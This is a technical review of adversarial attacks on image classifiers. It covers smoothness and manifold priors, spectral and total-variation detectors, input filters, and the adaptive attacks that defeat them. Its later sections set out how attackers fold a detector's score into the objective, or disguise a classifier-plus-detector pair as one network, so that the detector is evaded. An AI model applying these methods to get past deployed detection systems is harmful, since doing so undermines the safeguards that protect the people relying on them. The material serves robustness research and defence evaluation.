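# Smoothness and manifold priors on adversarial examples: detectability, attack strength and plausibility

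## What is an adversarial example, and what does a prior add to the attack?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a trained model get it wrong, while the correct label stays the same. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a cat can make an image classifier label it as something else, even though people still see a cat. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013. A slight edit can also make a malware detector classify a malicious file as harmless, but most research uses images.

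Most attacks limit only the size of the change to the input, so the attacker can use any pattern within that limit. The smallest change that fools the model often resembles static that no camera would produce. A prior is an assumption, built into the attacker's search, about what natural inputs or natural changes to them look like. It narrows the choice of changes, so under the same size limit it can weaken the attack but not strengthen it.

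### The classifier and the size of a change

An image is a list x of d numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x) for the logits, the raw class scores that a network computes from x. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, which serve as class probabilities, and the classifier outputs the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), usually the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label y. An attacker keeps θ fixed and changes x to x′. The perturbation is δ = x′ − x.

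Three norms are in common use for measuring δ:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. Every pixel may move, but none by much.
- L2 is the Euclidean length of δ. It can stay small when many pixels change slightly.
- L0 counts the changed pixels and ignores how far each one moved.

An attack's budget, ε, is the maximum size of the perturbation under one of these norms. Typical L∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes), which let each colour value change by at most 8 or 4 steps on a 255-step scale. The attack success rate is the share of originally correctly classified inputs that the attack makes the model misclassify within that budget. Carlini and Wagner used all three norms but warned that none is a perfect measure of how similar images look to people.

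### Two standard attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget. In the version that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test, the attacker works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest.
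3. Move each pixel a small step α up or down, according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Project the result, that is, replace it by the nearest point inside the budget, and go back to step 2.

The older fast gradient sign method is PGD with a single step of size ε from x itself. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

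The Carlini–Wagner attack instead looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t (a targeted attack; an untargeted one accepts any wrong label).

1. Define a function f that is zero or less only when the model outputs t. The best choice in their tests was the gap between the largest other logit and the logit of t, cut off at zero.
2. Minimise ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ) by gradient descent, where the constant c sets how much fooling the model counts against staying close.
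3. Keep the pixel values valid by writing x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising w, which may take any value.
4. Repeat with other values of c, by binary search, and keep the smallest one that still yields the label t.

They used attacks of this family to fool networks protected by defensive distillation on every image they tried. That defence, which retrains a network on its own softened outputs, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

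### What the attacker knows

Both procedures need the model's gradients, so they assume a white-box setting, in which the attacker has the architecture and the weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs, but gradient-free search still works. For example, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an evolutionary optimiser that scores 22 candidate images per round and shifts its sampling towards the better ones. The other black-box method is transfer, where the attacker builds the example on a substitute model and hopes it also fools the target model.

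Adversarial training is the main defence. Mądry and colleagues formulate it as choosing θ to minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any permitted δ can cause. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and trains the network on the perturbed images with their correct labels. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate against white-box PGD and 64% accurate against the weaker transfer attacks.

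Those figures are now out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviews the 186 adversarially trained models on the public leaderboard RobustBench. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there reaches 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks, at an L∞ budget of 8/255. It classifies 93.6% of unchanged images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Across all 98 models for that budget, accuracy on unchanged images is on average 12 points lower than that of the best ordinary model and about 7.6 points lower than that of an ordinary model with a similar architecture. The increased difficulty of norm-bounded attacks is one reason why attackers and evaluators look at other kinds of change.

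### Three ways to impose a prior

The mildest way to add a prior is to penalise changes that look unnatural. The attacker maximises L(θ, x + δ, y) − λR(δ), where R is large for such changes. A common choice for R is total variation, the sum of absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. The attacker can still choose an unnatural change if it raises the loss enough, and the result depends on the weight λ. Carlini and Wagner's attack was similarly sensitive to its constant c. On handwritten digits, it rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary.

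Projection is stricter because after every step the attacker replaces the current point with the nearest one that satisfies the prior. As a simple example of such a prior, *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) requires δ to be a combination of the directions in which a class's training images vary most (the leading eigenvectors of the class's covariance matrix). Projecting onto the set of these combinations takes one matrix multiplication, but adding an arbitrary norm bound makes finding the nearest allowed point a separate optimisation problem. The paper therefore uses an L2 budget and searches over the coefficients of the eigenvectors instead.

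The third way to impose a prior is a change of variables. The attacker optimises another quantity, which a fixed function turns into an image that always satisfies the prior. For a smooth perturbation, the attacker can set δ = Kw, where K is a blur and w is an unconstrained signal. The gradient with respect to w is then Kᵀg, where g is the gradient with respect to the image. A more ambitious version uses a generative model G, a network trained to turn short lists of numbers (latent codes) into realistic images. Xiao and colleagues first find a code that reproduces x, then search for the most damaging code within a distance ε of that code.

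This ε limits the change in the code, not in the pixels, and two nearby codes can give images far apart. Xiao and colleagues chose ε by the quality of the generated images, setting it to 1 for handwritten digits and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Codes can also fall outside the region on which the generator was trained. Reznik and colleagues, whose generator takes a code of 128 numbers, therefore shrink any code longer than 11.5, slightly above the typical length of about 11.3 in training. Their method combines a change of variables with a projection.

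The choice between projection and substitution hardly matters for an easy constraint. Carlini and Wagner compared methods of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, and with their best objective the average L2 change on handwritten digits was 3.41 with projection and 3.47 with the tanh substitution. Restricting an attack to natural images is harder because nobody has an exact description of that set. Attackers project onto an approximation of it or search through one, and errors in the approximation carry over into the attack.

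### The attack as a draw from two distributions

There is a tidy way to see what penalties and generative models have in common. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, treat an adversarial example as a sample from a product,

p(x′) ∝ exp(−c₂ f(x′)) · exp(−c₁ D(x, x′)).

The first factor is large where the model errs in the desired way, and the second is large where x′ is a likely variant of the original, as measured by the distance D. The negative logarithm of the product is c₁D + c₂f plus a constant, which is the penalty form again, so the most probable x′ is the one that minimises the penalised objective. Their first theorem also shows that gradient descent on this objective, with suitable random noise added at each step (Langevin Monte Carlo), samples from the product.

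On this reading, an attack with a plain norm penalty already has a crude prior. A squared L2 penalty corresponds to a Gaussian distribution centred on x, which gives soft shading and pixel static the same probability if they have the same L2 norm. The 2023 paper replaces the Gaussian with a generative model fitted to the original image, or to copies of it altered in ways the attacker believes preserve its meaning, such as rotation and scaling.

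The product also explains why single-image attacks that fool an adversarially trained classifier typically lose the original meaning, a problem Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*. With such a classifier, samples from the first factor alone look like recognisable members of the target class, so the two factors overlap little. They address this by widening the second factor from one picture of a particular dog to many pictures of that dog.

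### What a constraint costs to first order

To find how much further an attacker must go when a prior rules out most directions, we first calculate the distance needed without a prior. For small changes the loss is nearly linear, L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ, where g is the gradient. Suppose the model makes an error once the loss rises by h. Without a constraint, the best direction is along g. A step of length r in that direction raises the loss by r|g|, so the attacker needs r = h/|g|.

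Now let P be the projection onto the allowed directions. An allowed δ satisfies Pδ = δ, so g·δ = (Pg)·δ, which is at most |Pg| times the length of δ. The attacker does best by moving along Pg and needs r = h/|Pg|. The required Euclidean distance has grown by the factor

|g| / |Pg|.

If g points in a random direction relative to the k allowed dimensions out of d, its squared length spreads evenly over all d dimensions, so |Pg|² is about (k/d)|g|². Restricting the attack to the allowed dimensions then multiplies the distance by about √(d/k). An ImageNet classifier that takes 224 × 224 colour images has d ≈ 150,000. With k = 1,000, the restriction rules out more than 99% of the dimensions but multiplies the distance by only about 12 (√150).

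Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this square-root law for linear classifiers and random subspaces and tested it on four image networks. When the subspace had between a hundredth and a quarter of the full dimension, the measured distance averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. Their proof for nonlinear classifiers assumes that the decision boundary is very flat. At k/d = 1/150, their sufficient condition is a radius of curvature at least 750 times the distance from the image to the boundary. Their evidence for flatness comes from two-dimensional slices, because the full curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions.

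The law assumes that the allowed directions are random, but smooth directions and directions along the data are not. For these, the factor depends on the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in the allowed directions, regardless of how many there are. If the share is a quarter, the factor is 2; if it is one ten-thousandth, the factor is 100. The share has to be measured for each model and prior. The formula also assumes Euclidean length and straight constraint sets, so for a curved data manifold it describes only short steps from x.

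Restricting a perturbation to a small subspace can make it much larger without making it visible. Fawzi and colleagues built perturbations from shifted and scaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", in a subspace with 228 times fewer dimensions than the image space. The random-direction formula would predict that such a perturbation must be 15 times larger than an unrestricted one to fool the network, yet the altered image looked the same as the original and the network labelled it a pineapple.

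### Imperceptible, plausible and label-preserving

A perturbation is imperceptible if an observer cannot tell that the input was changed. An input is plausible if it could pass for an ordinary sample from its source, even if it visibly differs from the original. It is label-preserving if people still give it the original label. Papers often conflate these properties under words such as "natural", although each can hold when another does not.

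Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier err by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. The change is imperceptible, but whether the image is also plausible depends on the test, because a statistical check of the lowest bits could find a pattern that ordinary photographs lack.

Conversely, an image can be entirely plausible yet visibly different from the original, like the dog in a new pose or against a new background in the 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing such images on people, compares human ratings of how modified an image seems with ratings for unmodified images from the same source. The paper calls the result imperceptibility, but because people judge each image on its own, it is closer to plausibility in the sense above. The source also matters, because many ImageNet photographs are old, badly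 lit and low in resolution, and an adversarial example with the same flaws fits in among them.

An image can have a clear label without being plausible. The images that Reznik and colleagues generated do not necessarily look natural, but people classified them consistently. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's answer 85 to 87% of the time. These images have no original, so their label is the one people agree on. Participants also chose between only two classes, which is easier than naming the object unprompted.

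An attacker can change a handwritten 7 so much that it becomes a plausible 1, and a classifier that then answers "1" has made no mistake. Xiao and colleagues guard against this with generators that take the class label as an extra input. This works only if the generator's images match their labels. If it is given the label 7 but produces an image that people read as a 1, a classifier that answers "1" is counted as fooled even though it is right.

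## Why can unconstrained perturbations be detected or filtered out?

In nearly all photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. The ordinary gradient attacks described above change each pixel without regard to its neighbours, and the result looks like faint static. A detector can measure this static, and a filter can remove some of it. Both work best when the attack changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. Both also make errors on unattacked photographs, especially those with fine texture or heavy compression.

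### Regularities of natural images

Most of a photograph shows surfaces whose brightness changes slowly, such as sky, skin or a wall. Large jumps between neighbouring pixels occur mainly at edges and in textures. The Fourier transform expresses this regularity by writing the image as a sum of waves, each with a spatial frequency (the number of light–dark cycles across the image) and a power (the square of the wave's size).

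In natural scenes, power falls roughly as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency cuts the power to about a quarter. *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) gives the falloff as 1/f, which is the same law if it refers to amplitude, since power is amplitude squared. Detectors of AI-generated images also rely on this falloff, because transposed convolutions, a common type of layer in image generators, leave patterns that break it.

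Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel has the same expected power at every frequency, so it stands out most at high frequencies, where photographs have the least power. Suppose a 224 × 224 greyscale image has power that falls exactly with the square of frequency, and pixel values with a standard deviation of 0.25. Random noise of ±8/255 has only 1.6% of the image's variance, but it adds about 12% to the power at the highest horizontal frequency, compared with about 0.1% at a tenth of that frequency. Real photographs deviate from this relationship, so a detector has to combine evidence from many frequencies.

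Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *BlurGuard*, plotted the spectra of photographs before and after several methods had added norm-bounded adversarial noise. The noise was hard to see in the pictures but noticeably shifted their spectra.

### Why gradient steps produce static

The gradient of the loss has a separate entry for each pixel and colour channel. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Smooth Adversarial Examples* that an attack that minimises the loss plus a plain norm penalty updates each pixel independently. Its objective has no term that encourages neighbouring pixels to change together.

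Attacks that use only the signs of the gradient, such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD, make the perturbation rougher. If four neighbouring pixels have gradient entries of 0.9, −0.001, 0.002 and −0.7, a step proportional to the gradient would hardly change the middle two, but a sign step moves all four by the same amount, up, down, up and down. Pixels in a blank sky therefore change as much as the pixels that matter most to the classifier. A full sign step also has the greatest Euclidean length that an L∞ budget of ε allows, which is ε√d for an input with d values.

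*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) describes the result as high-frequency noise. Strictly, random signs spread power evenly over all frequencies, but on a square pixel grid three quarters of those frequencies are above half the maximum in at least one direction, so most of the energy is in fine detail.

### Total variation of a small patch

Total variation puts a number on this roughness. For horizontal and vertical neighbours, the formula is

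TV(x) = Σ |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)| + Σ |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)|.

A flat grey 8 × 8 patch has a total variation of zero. It contains 56 horizontal and 56 vertical pairs of neighbouring pixels. If a perturbation adds or subtracts 8/255 at random at each pixel, two neighbours receive the same sign half of the time and stay equal, and otherwise they differ by 16/255. The expected difference is therefore 8/255 per pair, and the expected total variation is 112 × 8/255, or about 3.5.

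A perturbation can instead be a ramp that rises steadily from −8/255 at the left edge to +8/255 at the right. Each of the eight rows climbs by 16/255 and vertical neighbours are equal, so the total variation is 8 × 16/255, or about 0.5. The ramp and the noise have the same L∞ norm, but the noise has seven times the total variation.

A simple filter that replaces each pixel with the average of the 3 × 3 square around it also separates the noise from the ramp. The noise shrinks to a third of its original standard deviation because each new value averages nine independent ones. The typical difference between neighbours shrinks further, to about a fifth, because adjacent squares share six of their nine pixels. The filter leaves the interior of the ramp unchanged, since each value there already equals the average of its surroundings.

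This filter would therefore barely weaken a ramp perturbation that could fool the classifier. Total variation alone does not identify an attack either, because a clean patch of grass or gravel can easily have a total variation above 3.5.

### Comparing gradient energy with pixel values

Corbino's detector applies a similar idea to a whole image and needs neither training nor access to the classifier. The gradient here is the change in brightness from one pixel to the next, not the gradient of the loss. The procedure has four steps:

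1. Convert the image to greyscale and repeat the border pixels once on each side.
2. Estimate the horizontal and vertical gradients, square them and take a weighted sum.
3. Divide this gradient energy by the sum of the squared pixel values. The ratio, T, stays the same if the whole image becomes brighter by a constant factor.
4. Flag the image if T exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, measure T on clean images and choose the value that only an acceptable share of them exceed.

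Corbino tested the ratio on a standard photograph of peppers, with SqueezeNet (a small image classifier) as the target and a budget of 16/255. FGSM raised T to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value, depending on the formula for estimating gradients. PGD raised it to only 1.9 to 2.2 times, even though it made the classifier far more confident in the wrong label. PGD adds up many small steps and leaves some pixels short of the limit, so its perturbation has less energy. As a control, Corbino added a smooth wave with the same maximum amplitude, and T stayed within 1% of its clean value. This confirms that T responds to frequency, but the wave was not an attack on the classifier.

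A test on one photograph cannot give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Clean photographs differ widely in texture, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging clean photographs of foliage might also miss the attacked photograph of peppers.

### Classifiers trained on Fourier spectra

A detector can instead learn the difference from examples. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) attacked CIFAR-10 images that a VGG-16 network had classified correctly and paired each successfully attacked image with its original. They computed the Fourier transform of each colour channel and kept the magnitudes, which gives 3,072 numbers per image. For each attack method, they trained a separate logistic regression, a weighted sum with a threshold, to distinguish attacked images from clean ones. The perturbation limit for FGSM and PGD was 0.03, close to 8/255.

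In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) used the same features with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. They attacked a WideResNet-28-10 without adversarial training, using AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. They also tested versions of ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels.

Both papers report how many attacks the detectors missed. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their other scores, assuming that the test sets used by Lorenz and colleagues held equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

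| Study and images | Attack | Attacks missed | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 1.5% | about 2% |
| Same | PGD | 6.7% | about 6% |
| Same | Carlini–Wagner | 49% | about 42% |
| Lorenz and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack | 0% | about 8% |
| Same | Carlini–Wagner | 43% | about 56% |
| Same, ImageNet at 32 × 32 | AutoAttack | 11% | about 34% |
| Same, ImageNet at 64 × 64 | AutoAttack | 4.3% | about 39% |

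In the Carlini–Wagner rows, detection is close to guessing. That attack has no smoothness prior, but it looks for the smallest change that works, so its perturbations have little energy to detect in the spectrum. DeepFool, which also stops near the closest decision boundary, was about as hard to detect. A perturbation can therefore escape these detectors by being either small or smooth.

Lorenz and colleagues describe the detection of AutoAttack as close to perfect and conclude that gradient attacks become easier to detect at higher resolution. False alarms weaken both claims for detectors that use only the image. From 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 pixels, these detectors missed fewer attacks but raised more false alarms. The claims are better supported for a second version of the detector, which also uses the spectra of the network's internal feature maps. At 32 × 32 pixels, it missed 0.3% of the AutoAttack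 images and flagged about 0.3% of the clean ones. Access to the network also helped Harder and colleagues, who reached 87% accuracy on Carlini–Wagner images using the phases (the positions of the waves) in feature maps, while the phases of the input image were useless.

When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag more clean images than attacks. If one image in a thousand is an attack, the FGSM detector in the first row would flag more than 20 clean images for each attack it caught. The attackers in these experiments also did not try to evade the detector.

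Researchers disagree about which frequencies reveal an attack. Harder and colleagues trained detectors on separate quarters of the spectrum and measured the AUROC, the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one (50% is chance). For an iterated version of FGSM, the two middle quarters each gave at least 98%, while the first and last gave 54% and 59%. They concluded that attacks mainly affect medium frequencies, and *Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Super-Resolvers Using Spectral Features* (2026) repeats the finding. However, the formula printed by Harder and colleagues lists the highest frequency in the middle and low frequencies at both ends. If their detectors used that order, the results point to high frequencies.

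*DE-FIVE* (2026), which proposes a detector for malicious images sent to AI models as prompts, cites the opposite effect, a marked weakening of high frequencies in attacked images. Its detector combines the ratio of high- to low-frequency energy with the spectral entropy, which is large when energy is spread evenly over the spectrum. Strong high frequencies do not prove an attack, because software that enlarges images adds them by design. A detector for enlarged images therefore has to tell genuine detail from malicious detail.

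*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines 51 measurements per image, of which 39 describe brightness gradients and nine describe the spectrum. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, small classifiers trained on these measurements were 97.8% to 99.85% accurate on the types of attack they had seen in training. Their accuracy fell as low as 86.2% on unseen attacks. In that worst case the AUROC was still 99.2%, so the classifiers nearly always ranked attacked images above clean ones, but the threshold learned from one attack was wrong for the other.

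The classifiers were at least 98.4% accurate on Carlini–Wagner images, compared with the 55% that Harder and colleagues obtained from image spectra. The richer measurements may explain the gap, or the classifiers may have learned traces of how the attacked images were resized and saved. Testing them on clean images resized and saved the same way would settle the question.

### Making a perturbation visible

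Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues designed a magnifier for human eyes that needs only the suspect image. It computes

mag(x) = (x − μ) / (βσ + (1 − β)σ₀),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the pixels around each point, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the whole image. The local mean comes from a bilateral filter, which averages nearby pixels but gives less weight to those with very different values, so it does not blur across edges. The constant β, which they set to 0.8, controls how strongly the magnifier adapts to each region.

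In an image with σ₀ = 0.25, a flat region carrying noise of ±8/255 has a σ of about 0.03 and a denominator of about 0.075, so the formula enlarges the noise roughly 13 times. A textured region with σ = 0.2 has a denominator of 0.21, so the noise grows only about fivefold and stays hidden beneath the texture, which the formula also enlarges. The magnifier therefore exposes perturbations mostly in smooth areas, where sign-based attacks change pixels even though this does little to help the attack.

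Zhang and colleagues showed that it makes the patterns of several popular attacks visible, including a universal perturbation, which is a single pattern that fools a network on many different images. They presented example pictures but no detection experiment, so they do not report how often viewers would mistake camera noise or compression artefacts for an attack.

### What input filters remove

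A filter changes every input before classification, without deciding whether the input is an attack. If the attacker did not anticipate the filter, it may remove enough of the perturbation to restore the correct label. The filter also removes information from clean images.

JPEG compression divides an image into 8 × 8 blocks, writes each block as a sum of waves, and rounds each wave's size to a multiple of a set step. The steps are larger for fast waves, which people see less well. In the standard table for brightness at quality 50, they range from about 10 for the slowest waves to about 100 for the fastest, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. Random noise of ±8 on a flat grey patch contributes about 8 to each wave. Anything below half a step rounds to zero, so compression removes the noise in the fastest waves but leaves much of it in the slowest. At quality 90 the steps are five times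 smaller, and some noise remains in waves of every speed. Compression also removes fine texture from clean images and can create visible block edges.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, spaced 17 steps apart on the 255-step scale. If a clean value lies exactly on a level, a change of 8 rounds back to it and disappears. But if clean values are spread evenly between levels, a change of 8 moves a pixel to the next level 47% of the time, which turns it into a change of 17. On average the perturbation keeps its full size, and the rounding adds noise. The method therefore suits images whose values cluster near the levels, such as black-and-white handwritten digits. In photographs it turns smooth shading into bands.

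Total-variation denoising replaces the input x′ by the image z that minimises

½‖z − x′‖² + λTV(z).

The first term keeps z close to the input, and the second favours smooth patches. An isolated pixel that stands out by h differs from four neighbours and adds 4h to the total variation. A straight edge of the same height adds only h per pixel of its length. The filter therefore flattens isolated specks before it weakens edges. The textures of grass, fur and fabric also consist of small, rapid changes, so a large λ erases them too, including details that might distinguish one dog breed from another.

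Purification uses a generative model as the filter. With a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images step by step, the defender adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then runs the model to remove both. Adding more noise removes more of the attack, but the model then has to generate more of the image, and a generated detail can change the class. Purification may also leave its own traces, since *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* cites a finding that diffusion models often fail to reproduce the medium frequencies of real images.

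How much a filter reduces clean accuracy depends on its strength and on whether the classifier was trained on images filtered the same way. The size of the pixel changes alone does not predict the reduction well. Rounding to 4 bits changes a clean pixel by up to 8.5/255, slightly more than an attack with a budget of 8/255 can. But the rounding errors do not follow the gradient of the loss, so to first order they harm the classifier much less.

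A weak filter may stop few attacks. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues built attacks on an Inception-v3 network and tested them on a copy with a bilateral filter in front. The four ordinary attacks still succeeded on 77% to 100% of images, compared with 97% to 100% without the filter. The filter was narrow, with a width of 0.5. If that width is in pixels, the filter reduces independent noise by only about a third. Zhang and colleagues do not report whether the filter made the network less accurate on clean images.

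Filters have worked better against adversarial noise used for protection. Some owners of photographs add such noise before publication so that AI editing tools fail on them. *BlurGuard* cites studies in which JPEG compression and diffusion purification neutralised this protection. The owner has to choose the noise before publication, and anyone who wants to edit the picture can then try one filter after another.

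### When JPEG compression resembles an attack

Compression alters the same fine detail as many attacks, so a detector can confuse the two. Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) found this in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* when they tried to detect their own attacks. These were fake portraits they had generated and then perturbed, within a budget of 2/255, so that deepfake detectors would accept them as real.

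To detect perturbed portraits, one study cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the scores of eight deepfake detectors changed. A random forest trained on these 24 changes separated perturbed portraits from clean ones with an AUROC of 98%, and it flagged fewer than 0.5% of unperturbed fakes as perturbed.

They then applied ordinary processing to 20 real photographs and compared the resulting 24 changes with those typical of an attack, using cosine similarity (1 means the same direction). JPEG compression at quality 50, 70 and 80 gave similarities of 0.92 to 0.96. Mild random noise gave 0.89, and blurring gave 0.67 to 0.77.

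In a larger test set from an international deepfake competition, the random forest flagged 87.2% of real images with an estimated JPEG quality below 50 as attacks. This false-positive rate fell steadily as quality rose but was still 6.7% at quality 90 and above. Kim and colleagues had to estimate quality from block artefacts because the organisers released no processing records.

This signature describes how a panel of detectors responds to cropping, not the image's spectrum, so spectral detectors may not all make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues also simulated JPEG compression at quality 80 while building the attacks, which may have made the detectors' responses to attacked and compressed images more alike. The responses still differed enough for a random forest to separate 400 attacked images from 400 compressed real ones with an AUROC of 95% in a controlled comparison. Kim and colleagues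 think this suggests that training on compressed photographs could reduce the false alarms.

A different method failed in a similar way. It flagged images whose internal features in a deepfake detector lay far from those of typical real or fake images. In one detector, real photographs compressed at quality 60 lay farther out than the attacked images in almost every comparison (AUROC 2%).

Their most successful method replaced each pixel with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood and measured how much a deepfake detector's output changed. This filter should remove the effect of a perturbation in fine detail, so the output should change a lot when an image contains one. With the best of six detectors, the AUROC was between 81% and 98% on four kinds of attacked images.

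Compression also weakened this signal. On face-swap images, the AUROC fell from 89% without compression to 68% at quality 80 and to 47%, about chance, at quality 70. When Kim and colleagues combined several filters, the 3 × 3 median had the most weight on uncompressed images but almost none at quality 80, where a 5 × 5 median had the most. JPEG compression at that quality had already removed much of the finest detail, which the smaller filter depends on.

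## Do detectors and filters still work against an attacker who knows about them?

Most detectors and filters fail against an attacker who knows about them. In most of the tests described above, the attacker did not try to evade the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the detector to search for an input that fools both the detector and the classifier. Adaptive attacks have defeated most published detectors, often with perturbations hardly larger than those of attacks that ignore the detector. Some defences force the attacker to make larger changes, mainly on simple images.

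### Adding the detector to the attack

A detector computes a score s(x′) and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold τ. If the attacker can compute the gradient of s, evading the detector becomes a second goal in the same search. *USAD* (2026), which proposes a statistical detector, tests it by running PGD on the classifier's loss minus the detection score. For a single image, and with a weight λ on the score, the attacker maximises

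L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ·s(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

If s is total variation, the second term is a smoothness penalty like the one described earlier, but applied to the whole image instead of the perturbation. An attacker can therefore use a smoothness prior against a detector that looks for static. The score only has to fall below the threshold τ, so the term can also be max(s − τ, 0), which is zero once the image passes.

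An attacker needs no extra term for a filter, because they can treat it as the network's first layer and attack the two together. Some filters make the gradient harder to use. The rounding in JPEG compression has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker runs the real filter forwards but computes gradients through a smooth approximation. A random filter gives a different gradient each time, so the attacker averages the gradients over many runs. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of nine defences accepted at a 2018 conference relied on obstructed gradients, and that Athalye and colleagues got past all seven.

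### The ten-detector study

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers against three kinds of attacker, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits. The first attacker does not know about the detector and runs the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack. The second knows the detector and its weights. The third knows the detection method but not the weights, and attacks a copy trained on different data.

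They measured how far the attacker had to move an image as a mean L2 distance, which was 2.05 for an undefended network on MNIST. A dash in the table marks a test they did not run or did not need.

| Detector | Attack that ignores it | Attack aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | Detects 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeds, at a distance of 2.26 on MNIST |
| Separate network trained on attacks | Detects 98% on MNIST | Always succeeds, at 2.31 on MNIST |
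| Network that reads inner layers | Detects 81% on CIFAR-10 but flags 28% of clean images | Succeeds, at 0.227 instead of 0.169 on CIFAR-10 |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds |
| Classifier that sees only the first principal components | – | Easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of inner layers | First stage detects 62% on MNIST but flags 37% of clean images | – |
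| Statistical test on sets of images | Fails on both | – |
| Density in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds, at 3.81 on MNIST |
| Disagreement under random dropout | Detects 75% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on 98%, at 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10 |
| 3 × 3 averaging filter | Corrects 80% of attacks | Succeeds at no greater distance |

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their inventors believed, even when the attacker didn't try to evade them. The original papers had often tested them against weaker attacks. For example, the network that reads inner layers detected 99% of FGSM examples but only 81% of Carlini–Wagner examples.

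On MNIST, the two detectors at the top of the table failed only when Carlini and Wagner attacked them directly. On CIFAR-10, they already failed against the attacker who ignored them, because to catch 70% of attacks they had to flag 40% of clean images. To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, they treated the pair as one network with an additional class, "adversarial", whose logit is

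(Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ,

where Z_D(x) is positive when the detector flags x. As long as the largest ordinary logit is positive, the additional class wins exactly when the detector flags the image. Any image that the combined network puts in an ordinary class has therefore passed the detector, and the standard attack works without further changes. It succeeded on every MNIST image, with perturbations 10 to 13% larger than on the undefended network.

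One supposed signature of adversarial examples was an artefact of MNIST. Attacked digits had unusually large weights on the last principal components, the directions in which the training images vary least. These components consist mainly of pixels near the border, which are almost always zero because MNIST digits are centred on a black background. The last 74 of the 784 components account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. An ordinary attack makes some border pixels slightly brighter, which is easy to detect. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference between clean and attacked images on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST an attacker can evade detection by leaving the last components unchanged.

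How well the density detector worked also depended on the dataset. It flags an image if its features in the last hidden layer lie far from those of training images in the same class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial example had a higher density than the original 80% of the time, so the detector could not work. On MNIST, evading it required the largest increase in distance from the original image, from 2.05 to 3.81. A distance of 3.81 is a typical change of about 0.14 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which people begin to notice.

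The dropout detector switches off random units in the network, repeats the classification and flags images on which the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with the combined network described above, but it still detected 60% of the adversarial examples because the uncertainty score varied too much in size for gradient descent to work well. They then fixed several random versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them put in the target class, which succeeded 98% of the time. The first attack alone would have made the defence look effective. On CIFAR-10, adversarial images had to be about five times as far from the originals to evade the detector, but the change was still only about 5/255 per colour value and imperceptible.

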